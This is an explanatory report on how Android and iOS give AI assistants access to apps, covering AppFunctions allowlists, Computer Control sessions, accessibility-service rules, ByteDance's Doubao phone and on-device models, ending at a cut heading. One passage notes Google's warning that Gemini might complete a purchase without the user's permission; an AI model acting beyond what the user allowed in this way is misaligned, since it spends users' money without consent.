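Google has changed the rule on callers several times, but no version has allowed an ordinary assistant from the app store to call functions. The rule centres on a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. Fahrezi's *Add AppFunctions related permissions* originally gave it to preinstalled apps that held the assistant role, so the phone maker had to install the assistant and the user had to choose it.

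Fahrezi's version had a second permission for the preinstalled software that produces suggestions in the system's own interface. That software has to follow Android's privacy rules for Content Capture. App developers could refuse callers that held only the ordinary permission, but not those that held the second one.

Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission* then dropped the assistant role from the rule and gave the permission to privileged system apps instead. A preloaded assistant could now call functions without being the default, so access depended more on the phone maker's decision and less on the user's.

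In the next version, Liao's *Merge "Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission" into main* made it a normal permission, which needs no approval. But the same change required the caller to be on an allowlist stored on the phone and made each assistant's access subject to the user's approval, so holding the permission was not enough by itself.

According to utzcoz, each entry on the allowlist consists of an app's unique package name and the fingerprint of its signing certificate. The certificate stops an impostor from passing as Gemini by using its package name. Android builds the list from three sources: a fixed entry for the command-line shell that developers use for testing, a configuration setting that can change without a new version of Android, and any assistants that a developer adds to a test phone from a connected computer.

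An assistant on the list doesn't automatically get access to every app. Android stores a separate grant for each pair of assistant and app, so a user could let Gemini create notes but not send messages. Grants can also be preset in the phone's system files, but the user's choice overrides them.

Android 17, released in June 2026, keeps this arrangement. Android Developers lists EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS as a normal permission, but says that Android checks the allowlist when an assistant makes a call and that the list may impose further requirements. Google's overview still describes the permission as privileged and says that only "authorized system assistants" receive it. Under either description, any app can call functions it has declared itself, but only an approved assistant can call those of other apps. Users can't approve an assistant they install from the app store, such as ChatGPT or Claude,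 even by making it the default assistant.

An older Android permission, EXECUTE_APP_ACTION, has almost the same description, but Android grants it to whichever assistant the user selects. It dates from Android 14 and helps only with apps whose developers have built actions for it. Still, it shows that Google has been willing to base this kind of access on the user's choice of assistant.

The allowlist would also be fairly easy to open technically, because a list of names and certificates, unlike the set of privileged apps, can grow after the phone is sold. The European Commission has ordered Google to open AppFunctions to outside assistants, and the main obstacle seems to be Google's policy on whom to approve.

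### How much control users have

Users at first had weak control over which assistants could use which apps, because apps' functions were available by default. Version 37.2, a later release of Android 17, lets developers change that. According to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, a developer can declare that an app supports user control while it is running, and Android then stops giving assistants "always allow" access to that app at installation. Otherwise, assistants keep that access until the user restricts or blocks it in settings.

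Google plans to ignore this declaration in a future release, presumably because user control will then apply to every app. For now, most users probably don't know there is anything to restrict.

Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a new "Agents" page in the privacy settings of a test version. According to its description, the page lists agents that can read information or act within apps, but it was still empty on the test phone. Version 37.2 appears to be the QPR2 update, whose public release Bonggolto reported on 10 November in *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (2026).

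### Why apps no longer learn which assistant is calling

Before Android 17, an app function received the caller's package name and signing certificate. A developer could use these to accept calls from Gemini and refuse all others, or the reverse. Google strongly recommended against this, and Android 17 made it impossible by always leaving the package name empty and marking the certificate as unknown.

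This removes one way for an app's owner to distort competition between assistants. Samsung, for example, makes both a gallery app and the Bixby assistant, but it can't use the caller's identity to let Bixby search the gallery while turning Gemini away. A food-delivery company likewise couldn't use the caller's identity to enforce a deal that sold one AI company exclusive use of its ordering function. If Google adds outside assistants to the allowlist, apps will have to treat them as they treat Gemini.

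Developers may also have good reasons to tell assistants apart, though. A bank might trust one assistant to confirm payments with the user but have seen another make mistakes. Under Android 17, it has to offer its payment function to every approved assistant or to none. It can add a safeguard, such as asking the user to confirm the payment in the bank's app, but that slows down the reliable assistant as much as the error-prone one. Disputes are also harder to settle. If a customer says an assistant placed an order by mistake, the app's own records don't show which assistant it was, and Android keeps its log for only a week.

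The user can still block one assistant and allow another, so Google has moved this choice from the app to the user. That seems better for competition, and it is reasonable for safety as long as Google approves assistants carefully. The developer in effect relies on Google's judgment about every assistant on the list.

Google can choose which apps' functions are available in Gemini, although apps can't choose among approved assistants. After declaring a function, the developer also has to register the app with Google and submit it before Gemini can use the function.

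### The rollout so far

Google presented AppFunctions as an early, beta-stage feature in Android Developers' *The Intelligent OS* in February 2026. In May 2026, Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, since revised, described the connection with Gemini as a private preview for trusted testers. Developers could already build functions for Android 16 and later, but Gemini couldn't yet call the functions most developers built.

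On 28 October 2026 Google announced the Connected Apps Platform, where developers can build and manage connections to Gemini and Google Search. Rao (2026), in *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*, reported that the preview would start with developers based in the United States and that the two products already had more than 50 connected apps. Li (2026), in *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini & Search*, listed Adobe, Dropbox, Instacart and OpenTable among the existing apps. This count is a poor measure of how widely AppFunctions is used, because connected apps also include services that Gemini reaches over the internet.

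A developer in the preview creates an "Android MCP" connected app, uploads the app to a testing track and names the testers. Until the connected app is published, Gemini can use its functions only for those testers, and only in the version the developer submitted. Google's documentation still calls AppFunctions an experimental preview. Few users are therefore likely to have Gemini calling functions in small developers' apps yet, and outside assistants' lack of access matters less now than it will if the system catches on.

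### App Intents on the iPhone

Apple's App Intents, introduced with iOS 16 in 2022, is older and does a similar job. A developer declares an action's name, its parameters, the items it works on and the code that carries it out. For common tasks, Apple publishes templates that set an action's name and the details it needs, so that Siri can recognize "send a message" in apps that describe it differently on screen. Google's system also allows predefined function types.

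The main difference is who can call these functions. On the iPhone, the callers are Siri and other parts of Apple's system, including Spotlight, the Action button and the Shortcuts app, where users combine actions into routines. An outside assistant can't search for other apps' intents or run them directly, and there is no allowlist it can join to gain that access.

The closest thing to an exception is a shortcut that the user has built in advance, such as one that sends a message through a particular app. An outside assistant can start the shortcut by name through a link. This works for a few fixed routines, but the user has to anticipate each one, and the phone switches to the Shortcuts app in the process. An assistant is much more useful if it can find actions without this setup.

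However, outside assistants can declare actions of their own, which Siri can then call. Apple's system therefore treats a rival assistant like any other app.

### What developers gain and lose

Developers can benefit from App Intents even if Siri never calls their actions, because users can run the same actions from elsewhere in iOS. AppFunctions benefits developers only when an approved assistant calls the function. An Android developer therefore depends more on assistants becoming popular and on being accepted by Google.

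Declaring functions may let users reach an app by voice when they wouldn't have opened it. The developer also controls what the assistant can do. A createNote function can reject a note without a title and return a clear error, whereas an assistant that taps through the app may get stuck on an unexpected dialog. Unlike an online MCP tool, an app function doesn't require the developer to run a server.

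The drawback is that users stop seeing the app. A food-delivery company makes money partly from restaurants that pay for a prominent place on its screens, and from customers who add a dessert when the app suggests one. An assistant that orders the usual dinner through a function skips both. If the user asks only for "a pizza", the assistant may also get to choose which delivery company receives the order. According to utzcoz's summary, Google wants developers to measure success by completed tasks instead of by how often people open an app. That makes sense for a note-taking app with a subscription but is less attractive to a business that sells its users' attention.

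Developers on both systems can opt out by declaring no functions. A company could also declare harmless functions and withhold valuable ones, for example by letting assistants check on a delivery but not place an order. Refusing access this way offers limited protection, though, because an assistant that can operate an app through its screen, as Android's Computer Control allows, doesn't need declared functions.

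### Sending the message to Anna

Suppose a user messages Anna in an app that has declared a sendMessage function, which takes a recipient and a text. When the user says "tell Anna I'll be late", Gemini writes a text such as "I'll be late tonight" and calls the function. Android runs its checks, the app sends the message, and Gemini confirms that it was sent. If the app can't find a match for the contact, it returns an error, and Gemini can ask the user for another way to reach Anna.

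Google says Gemini on Android can already make calls and send messages with the phone's default apps or WhatsApp, if the user allows it, so it doesn't need such a function for this part of the errand.

The other assistant can't find or call sendMessage, and its options depend on how Anna prefers to communicate. For an ordinary text message, it can request Android's permission to send texts, which the user grants in a dialog. Google Play's rules largely reserve that permission for default messaging, phone and assistant apps, so the assistant is more likely to qualify if it is the phone's default assistant. Once it has the permission, it can send the text without the messaging app.

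If a user asks the assistant to message Anna in a separate chat app, the assistant can usually open that app with the message already written, and the user taps send. This needs no special permission and lets the user catch mistakes, such as a message addressed to the wrong Anna. It is inconvenient when the user's hands are wet from cooking.

If Anna has written recently, an assistant with notification access may be able to reply without the tap. Many chat apps put a reply field in their notifications, and the assistant can fill it in and send the reply. It can't start a conversation this way or reply after the user dismisses the notification. The assistant can also email Anna through a connected account, if she is likely to read it before dinner.

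On an iPhone, the third-party assistant can also prepare a text message, but the user has to press send. Siri can send the message after a spoken request.

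## How assistants operate apps through the screen

A delivery company that wants customers to keep seeing its screens can choose not to declare an ordering function. An assistant can still prepare the order if it can look at the app's screen and tap as a person does. On some recent Android phones, Gemini does this through Computer Control, which runs the app on a hidden virtual screen. Assistants from the app store don't have access to Computer Control. They could use Android's accessibility service instead, but Google Play prohibits using it this way, and iOS has no comparable service.

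### A Computer Control session

Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control* gives the example of a user asking Gemini to reorder last week's groceries. To do this, Gemini requests a session from Android and lists up to six apps it needs. Android checks that Gemini holds the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission. According to utzcoz, Android also won't start a session while the phone is locked.

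The first time an assistant tries to operate each app, Android asks the user for permission. The dialog in a test version of Android 16 warned that the assistant could see and interact with other apps' screens even when those apps were in the background, according to 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’*. The user can allow one session, allow all future sessions, or refuse. A malicious app might try to cover the dialog with a harmless picture to trick the user into tapping "Allow", so Android filters out taps that reach the dialog through another window.

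If the user agrees, Android creates a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, and opens the grocery app on it. The app uses the data it already has on the phone, including the user's account, so the assistant can find last week's order. The user can keep using the real screen. Android gives the hidden display a virtual touchscreen and keyboard, and turns off animations because they would blur the screenshots.

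The assistant then works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, its language model works out what to press, and Android delivers the tap, swipe or text to the app. For a swipe, Android moves a simulated touch through a series of points in about half a second, slowing down towards the end. Android then signals to the assistant that the app has finished reacting. In the code that utzcoz read in March 2026, Android sent this signal after a fixed time: two seconds after a tap, two and a half after a swipe and three after opening an app. Google's programmers had marked this method as temporary. An assistant that waited for the signal every time would need at least 40 seconds for an order with twenty taps, plus the time its model takes to interpret each screenshot.

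The user can watch the work in a live view, which is a copy of the hidden display. According to Android Authority's *Android's new Computer Control feature* (2025), Android uses a copy because it can have any size, whereas resizing the original to fit the user's window could force the app to restart mid-task. The user can stop the task at any point or tap "Take control" and use the app directly. If the user opens the same grocery app from the home screen, Android warns that an assistant is using it and offers to stop the task.

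Gemini also returns control to the user without being asked. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists signing in, entering passwords or payment details, and finalizing a transaction as points where Gemini may pause. Gemini is also meant to ask before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. These safeguards are specific to Gemini. The developer guide describes handing over control as an option and doesn't require it before a payment, so another preloaded assistant could in principle press the payment button itself. Google warns that even Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and it makes the user responsible for such mistakes.

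According to the developer guide, Android allows one active session at a time, and the assistant works through the apps in that session one after another. An early change to Android, copied in e Foundation's *Primitive enforcement of session limit*, set a maximum of five sessions with a note to make the number configurable, and utzcoz still found a limit of five in March 2026. Developers should plan for one session, but the older code suggests that Google could raise the limit without redesigning the system.

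### Which assistants and phones qualify

Users cannot grant ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL to an assistant they have installed. *Add ComputerControl access to VirtualDeviceManager*, by the programmer Marvin Ramin, labels the permission "knownSigner" in the source code. Android therefore grants it only to apps whose signing certificate matches one on an approved list inside the operating system. Google's guide says the ComputerControl framework is for assistants that the phone maker preloads.

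According to Google's developer reference documentation, only the app that currently holds the assistant role can use Computer Control. A user who replaces Gemini with ChatGPT as the default assistant should therefore lose Gemini's ability to operate apps, and ChatGPT does not gain it. Switching has a bigger drawback than the settings page suggests, because no app-store assistant can replace this feature.

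ChatGPT does little as a default assistant so far. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in late November, in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, that it offers a voice mode and text answers. They also found unfinished code that would let ChatGPT make calls, send texts, pause music and read the screen, all using permissions that Android already offers to outside apps. None of the code they found would let ChatGPT press buttons in other apps.

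Gemini's screen automation, Google's name for the feature that uses Computer Control, reached the Galaxy S26 and then the Pixel 10 in March 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that the Pixel 11 and Samsung's newest folding phones followed over the summer, and that Google extended the feature to the UK, India and Japan in November. Motorola's first eligible phone, the Signature 27, became available for preorder in the United States that month. Users must be at least 18, and Google limits how often they can use the feature. In March the limit was five requests a day for free users and up to 120 for those on the most expensive plan, according to The Hans India's *Google Expands Gemini Task Automation to Pixel 10 Series*.

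Users can set screen automation to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". The setting may be hard to find. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, could not find it in the Gemini app and had to ask Gemini to do a task to find out whether the feature was available. Gemini then asked for permission for each app separately.

### Which apps Gemini can operate, and whether they can refuse

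Computer Control needs no cooperation from the app it operates, because the assistant works from screenshots, but Google decides which apps Gemini can use this way. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found the list that Google sends to phones from its servers. Gemini started in March with six apps, all for rides, food or coffee. On 12 November the list held 114 apps, eight more than two days earlier, and phones running an experimental version of Android received 20 more. The list identifies apps by package name and signing certificate, as the AppFunctions allowlist identifies assistants.

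The list also affects competition between apps. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato and Blinkit but not from their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. A customer who gets used to ordering through Gemini has a reason to leave a delivery company that isn't on the list, even if that company did nothing to keep Gemini out. Being on the list doesn't guarantee support. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on it, but Gemini could not yet operate them when Siddiqui tried.

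Android also limits what the assistant can open during a session. Under the strictest policy in Ramin's *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a session can open only the apps that the assistant named at the start. An assistant that named only a grocery app, for example, can't open the user's banking app. Android always blocks assistants from its own permission dialogs, so they can't approve new permissions for themselves.

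App developers have much less say. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* states that developers are "fully in control" if they use AppFunctions, but that the preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control. Google's developer guide describes no setting for opting out. Google's reference documentation allows changes to the list of permitted apps only if they make it more restrictive, so a phone maker could apparently remove an app but not add one.

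A developer can avoid screen automation by making its app available as a Connected App, an official connection to Gemini. According to Google's help page, screen automation doesn't work on those apps. A delivery company that builds such a connection can decide which actions to offer, but it has to accept Gemini as a way of reaching its customers. A company that wants no assistant in its app has to persuade Google to leave the app off the list or find a technical way to detect and block the automation.

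### The accessibility service as a fallback

Android's accessibility services let people use a phone when they can't see the screen or touch it easily. A screen reader, for example, needs access to what every app displays to read it aloud. Once the user turns on an accessibility service in the phone's settings, Android gives it a description of the window in front, including text and button positions. The service can then press those buttons, type and scroll in almost any app.

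This is nearly everything an assistant needs to run errands. If the app's developer has labelled the buttons, the assistant's language model can work from those labels instead of having to find the buttons in a picture. Companies that offer remote technical support also use accessibility services. Cobrowse's *Full device remote control* describes software that companies build into their own apps so that support staff can take over a customer's Android phone through an accessibility service, even when the phone is unattended.

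Google used the method too in May 2025, when it demonstrated a version of Project Astra, its experimental assistant, that scrolled through a document and then searched YouTube on an Android phone. According to Android Authority, the prototype combined screen recording with accessibility features, and Google played parts of the demo video at double speed. The assistant had to work on the real screen, so the owner couldn't use the phone while it ran, and a call or notification could have disrupted the task. Computer Control's hidden display avoids these problems, but only for the assistants that can use it.

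Malicious apps have also used accessibility services to spy on what people type and to trick them with fake screens laid over real ones, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Google tried to restrict which apps could use these services in 2017, but developers with legitimate uses objected. Android Police's *Google pauses accessibility app ban* (2017) reproduced the email in which Google suspended its deadline while it considered "responsible and innovative" uses. Since November 2021, Google Play has required developers of apps written for Android 12 or later to declare how they use accessibility services and obtain approval.

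Android itself has also become stricter. Since Android 13, users who install an app from outside an app store must lift a restriction in the app's settings before they can turn on its accessibility service. Android 14 let developers mark sensitive parts of a screen so that only services declared as tools for disabled people can read them.

### Google Play's rule against autonomous action

Google Play's current policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, prohibits any use of the API that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", which is central to what an assistant does. Google announced this wording in October 2025 and put it into effect on 28 January 2026, according to *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*. It described the change as a clarification of existing rules.

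Google still allows fixed automation, in which an app follows a script that a person has written, such as opening the calendar whenever the user plugs in a headset. The app may not work out its own steps from a request like "order my usual dinner", the ability that makes an assistant more useful than a script. Google exempts verified tools whose main purpose is to help disabled people, but it explicitly excludes assistants. A voice-controlled assistant for the general public therefore doesn't qualify, even if some of its users have a motor impairment.

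Google's reasons are that autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. These concerns are serious because an accessibility service isn't limited to a list of apps, and Android doesn't require it to show a live view or hand control to the user before a payment. A user who turns one on for an ordering assistant may also be letting it read their banking app.

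The rule would be easier to defend if outside developers had a safer alternative. Google tells them to use narrower tools instead of the accessibility service where possible, but they can't use Computer Control, the narrower tool for this job. Each decision makes sense on its own as a security measure, but together they leave Gemini as the only assistant on most of these phones that may plan and carry out a task in another app's screens.

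Google Play's rule applies only to apps that Google Play distributes. A developer can still offer an assistant with an accessibility service on its own website, and users who accept Android's extra warnings can install it. This option suits enthusiasts but not a company that wants millions of customers, because most of those customers never install anything from outside the store.

### ByteDance's Doubao phone

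A phone maker can also give an outside company's assistant more power than any app-store assistant has. The Chinese manufacturer ZTE did this with the Nubia M153, a phone built around Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that the phone went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495), only to developers and people in the industry. Users could ask Doubao to make bookings, place orders, track deliveries and reply to messages across several apps.

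Doubao could do this because ZTE gave it INJECT_EVENTS, the permission to send touches to any window. Android normally reserves this permission for the system, so ZTE, which builds its own version of Android, had to treat ByteDance's software as part of that system. An expert quoted in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* made the same point. Other experts told Yicai Global that the permission also lets Doubao read the screen, but it covers only input, so Doubao presumably had other privileges for reading. ZTE's arrangement was broader than Computer Control, which limits each session to the apps named at its start.

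ZTE had commercial reasons to take the risk. Its share of the phone market had fallen for years, and it saw AI phones as a way to become relevant again, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). It was also reportedly open to working with other language model makers.

Within days, people who used Doubao with WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, received warnings and were logged out. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported that several of Alibaba's apps, including the shopping site Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, refused logins from the phone. Chen Tang, an early buyer whom Tech Edition (2025) interviewed, could still log in to apps by hand, but once the assistant tried to control the apps, they limited or flagged Tang's accounts.

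The companies that gave reasons cited security. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone and suggested that users had triggered existing security checks. Some critics compared Doubao to a burglar, and banks argued, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare, that fraud would be harder to detect because they could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's.

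ByteDance replied that its assistant did no malicious hacking, but acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission. Its defenders thought the apps were protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Shopping apps earn money from customers' attention, and they lose that attention when an assistant does the browsing.

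Both explanations are probably right in part. Apps that handle money have good reason to look for simulated taps, because criminals use them. Tang's experience also fits Tencent's account of automatic checks that react to unusual behavior. Refusing all logins from the phone is harder to justify on security grounds, since it also shuts out a customer who taps by hand. The security argument is stronger for banks than for a shopping app where the customer still approves the payment.

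By 19 December 2025 ByteDance had backed down and restricted Doubao in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). App owners in all these areas have an obvious interest in knowing that a person is present. For example, an automated player can cheat other players, and an automated shopper can collect rewards meant to attract human attention.

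The episode shows the limits of a phone maker's permission. ZTE could let Doubao press any button, but it could not make WeChat or Alibaba accept those taps, because their own servers control account logins. Google reduces the risk of rejection by leaving many apps off its list of target apps. Gemini also returns control to the user before a payment, which gives app owners less to object to, although it still sends their apps taps that no person made.

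### The iPhone

iOS gives third-party apps no way to operate other apps. An app can display only its own screens and receive only the touches meant for it, and Apple offers outside developers no equivalent of Android's accessibility service. Apple builds the iPhone's accessibility features itself, including Voice Control, which lets a person press buttons by speaking. Another company's assistant can't use Voice Control to press them on the user's behalf.

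Companies that sell remote technical support have a strong incentive to offer full control of iPhones, but they haven't found a way. Cobrowse offers full control of a customer's device only on Android and Windows. With Workspace ONE Assist, support staff can control an Android phone but can only view an iPhone's screen, according to Omnissa's *Supported Platforms* (2026).

Like those support staff, an outside assistant can explain which button to press if the user shares the screen, but it can't press the button itself. Unlike the limits on Computer Control, this restriction doesn't depend on preinstallation deals, because Apple has no program through which an outside assistant could qualify. The restriction also protects iPhone users from the kind of malware that abuses accessibility services on Android.

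### Ordering the usual dinner

If the food-delivery app is on Google's list, Gemini can prepare the dinner order on the hidden display. In a test on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, Siddiqui asked Gemini to order from a nearby restaurant on Zomato. Gemini got past a screen about dark mode, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose a portion size, put it in the cart along with a free dessert, and then asked Siddiqui to pay. The dessert suggests that a delivery company's promotions can still influence an order when the assistant uses the app's screens, whereas a declared ordering function could skip the promotions.

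Gemini can also look for the "usual" dish in the app's order history. Singh had it repeat a coffee order from several weeks earlier, which worked after some back-and-forth. Two reviewers ran these tests with popular apps, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

The errand is still not hands-free. If the phone is locked, the user can wake Gemini by voice but must unlock the phone to start the session and touch it again to pay. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported unfinished code that would let approved apps work on a locked phone after the user pairs them with a PIN. Google could use this code to remove the unlocking step, but the user would still have to complete the payment unless Google changed Gemini's safeguards.

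The other assistant has two ways to order through the screen, both with drawbacks. One is available only if its maker offers a version outside Google Play, which the user can install before lifting Android's restriction and turning on the accessibility service. The assistant can then open the delivery app on the real screen, find the last order and press the button to repeat it, while the user leaves the phone alone. Whether it stops before paying depends on how its maker built it.

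An assistant installed from Google Play can at most follow a fixed script, such as opening the delivery app and pressing "Reorder" whenever the user asks for the usual dinner. The script would fail if the company moved the button or the restaurant ran out of the dish. Without a script, the assistant can only open the delivery app and tell the user what to order. On an iPhone, the user likewise has to do the rest by hand.

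## Language models built into the operating system

An assistant asked to order "my usual dinner" needs a language model to work out what that means. In 2023 and 2024, most people who used a language model on a phone used a chatbot app, which sent their words to the app maker's servers. Google and Apple were already starting to build models into their operating systems. Google announced in December 2023 that a small model would run on Android phones through a system service, and Apple announced its own on-device model in June 2024.

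Many Android phones now include a single Google model that apps share. Apple puts its own models on the iPhone and on servers, and uses them to run Siri AI. Outside developers can use some of this technology, but the limits on its use affect assistants more than most other apps.

### Gemini Nano and AICore

Android's built-in model is Gemini Nano, a small relative of the models behind the Gemini assistant. It runs inside AICore, a system service on phones with Android 14 or later. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the service runs AI models on the phone's processor, so features that use it work without an internet connection. Gemini Nano flags messages that may be scams, summarizes recordings in the Recorder app and suggests replies in WhatsApp through Google's keyboard.

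Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices in April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). That is a small share of the billions of Android devices in use, because the model needs a recent and fairly expensive phone. Google said the next version, Nano 4, is up to four times faster and uses up to 60% less battery. In August 2026, 9to5Google listed only the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's newest folding phones as supporting it. Google's most advanced assistant features, which it calls Gemini Intelligence, require at least 12 GB of memory, a flagship chip and version 3 or later of Gemini Nano.

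The Gemini assistant is a separate product from Gemini Nano and probably does much of its work on Google's servers. At *Gemini Nano on Android* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), a talk by two Google employees, an audience member asked whether a spoken question about the weather was processed on their phone. Florina Muntenescu wasn't sure but expected that it was processed remotely.

### Why one shared model beats five copies

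Oli Gaymond, who manages Android's AI products, estimated in the same talk that the smallest useful models take up about 1 GB and that the ones Google ships take up 3 to 4 GB in total. If five apps on a phone each brought their own copy of a 3 GB model, the copies would take up 15 GB, while a single copy held by the system and shared by all five would take up 3 GB.

| | Five separate copies | One shared copy |
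|---|---|---|
| Storage | 15 GB | 3 GB |
| Storage during an update, if the phone keeps the old and new versions | 30 GB | 6 GB |
| Memory needed to keep the model ready for every app | 15 GB | 3 GB |
| Memory left on a phone with 12 GB | None (3 GB short) | 9 GB |

The update row reflects that AICore keeps the old model for up to three days after an update, so that the phone can switch back without another large download. The memory rows are simplified and omit the additional memory that each request needs.

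Android wouldn't keep five apps with their own models in memory at once. It would close some to make room, and those apps would have to load their models again before they could answer. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 comes with 12GB of RAM* (2025) explains that loading several gigabytes for every request would be very slow. Google therefore reserves about 3 GB of the Pixel 10's memory for AICore and the phone's AI chip. Other apps can't use that memory, even when a large game runs short or the phone's owner never uses the AI features.

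An assistant that runs its own 3 GB model on a Pixel 10 can't use the 3 GB of memory that Google reserves. Together, the model and the reserved memory leave 6 GB for Android and every other app.

Apps that share a model may have to wait for one another. AICore queues requests and gives priority to the app the user is looking at. It processes each app's requests separately and doesn't keep the text afterwards, although the app that sent the request can.

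### What other apps may ask of Gemini Nano

Google used Gemini Nano in its own products before it let other companies use it. In 2025 Android Authority reported that developers could experiment with the model on Pixel 9 phones but couldn't release apps that used it. Google then opened it to developers through a set of programming tools called the ML Kit GenAI APIs. Apps can use these tools to summarize, proofread or rewrite text, describe an image or transcribe speech. They can also send the model their own prompts, with text and images. Developers pay nothing per request.

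Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes the limits AICore places on apps' requests. An app that makes too many requests in a short time gets an error, and it can also use up a longer allowance, such as a daily one. AICore accepts requests only from the app in the foreground. Android lets an app continue some work after the user leaves it if the app shows a notification, but AICore rejects requests from these apps too.

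The foreground rule hardly affects a photo app that writes a caption while the user waits. But an assistant carrying out a task has to open other apps, and once a food-delivery app is in front, for example, the assistant can no longer use Gemini Nano to decide what to do next. It can use the model to talk to the user but not to operate another app.

Google's own services can do more in the background. Magic Cue, for example, processes new data while a Pixel phone charges. An outside developer couldn't build the same feature on Gemini Nano under the current rules, because a charging phone usually has no app in the foreground.

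The obvious justification for a complete ban on background requests is battery life. Gaymond said that running a model nonstop drains the battery quickly, while 10 or 20 uses a day are no concern. But Google already limits this drain with an allowance for each app, and battery use matters much less when the phone is charging. Gaymond also said that overnight processing is a sensible way to handle large jobs. The ban therefore seems stricter than necessary to protect battery life. The European Commission's order to Google covers both on-device models and background work.

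### Why an assistant with its own model runs slower or stops

A developer who doesn't want these limits can put a different model in the app. Google offers a tool called LiteRT-LM for running one, but the developer then has to do the work that AICore does for Gemini Nano.

Speed is the first difficulty. A language model runs fastest on the phone's accelerators, the processors designed for this sort of calculation. Outside apps can use them, unlike the wake-word chip. aospbooks describes an Android interface that opens them to any app's own low-level code. But the chips differ between phones, so the developer has to test the model on each one. Google and the chip makers have already tuned Gemini Nano for the phones that support it. If the developer's version doesn't suit a phone's accelerator, the model has to use the main processor, which is slower and uses more power. Home Assistant's wake-word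 model, which is much smaller, drained batteries noticeably when it ran on the main processor.

Memory is the second difficulty. When a phone runs short, Android closes apps that the user isn't looking at, and closing one that holds 3 GB frees a lot of space. Gemini Nano avoids this on the Pixel 10 because it has reserved memory. The assistant role gives only limited help. Android keeps a service running for the default assistant, but that service is meant to stay small, so it can't be used to load a large model.

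The iPhone is stricter about background work. iOS normally suspends an app soon after the user leaves it, which also stops any model running inside the app, possibly halfway through an answer. Apple helps developers run their own models while the app is open. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described Core AI, a set of tools that converts models built with the widely used programming library PyTorch to run on Apple's chips.

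An app that runs its own model on the phone must also persuade people to accept a download of several gigabytes, which Gaymond said takes an "absolutely killer feature." These difficulties help explain why companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their assistants' models on servers. The phone app then only has to send the request and handle the reply, though it must still be running when the reply arrives in order to act on it.

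### Apple's models on the phone

Apple calls its AI features Apple Intelligence. In 2025 it added the Foundation Models framework, which lets other developers' apps send requests to the language model on the iPhone. As with Gemini Nano, the apps share a model that is already part of the operating system.

In June 2026 Apple described its third generation of models, which it "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two of the five run on the device and three on servers. The smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to calculate its answers. The larger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion, which would normally be too many for a phone. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the full model would need 10 GB of memory.

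Apple avoids this by keeping the full model in the phone's storage and loading only part of it into memory. A small part of the model that always stays in memory selects groups of parameters to suit each request, and the phone loads them alongside the parameters that every request uses. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time, taking up roughly 0.5 to 2 GB at four bits each.

Apple's model uses only some of its parameters at a time. It chooses them at the start and then only occasionally while it writes the answer, because phone storage is too slow for it to choose a new set for every word or part of a word, as other such models do. When Apple announced the larger model, the only iPhones that supported it were the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro models.

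Apple's own graders preferred the new small model's answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. These results show progress between Apple's models but don't compare them with other companies' models.

### Private Cloud Compute

Harder requests go to Apple's server models. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require using other software. Apple runs these models on Private Cloud Compute, a system meant to match the phone's protection of personal data. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said in remarks that 9to5Mac published that requests are never stored, that nobody, including Apple, can access them, and that outside researchers can keep checking this.

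Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's chips. For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple extended it to NVIDIA processors in Google's data centers, which makes its privacy promise harder to keep because another company now owns the buildings and machines. Apple's security description, quoted by 9to5Mac, lists several precautions. A dedicated process reads incoming data, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't immediately reach the model. The software that runs the model restarts often, which limits how long an intruder could stay. The encryption keys are in a separate virtual machine that outside data can't reach directly.

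Apple also keeps a record of every Google machine in the system, and others can verify that record cryptographically, according to *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27* (Tsai, 2026). The record is meant to stop anyone from secretly adding a machine that has been tampered with.

Google's Private AI Compute, the sealed cloud environment behind Magic Cue, rests on the same idea.

### Siri AI and Google's Gemini

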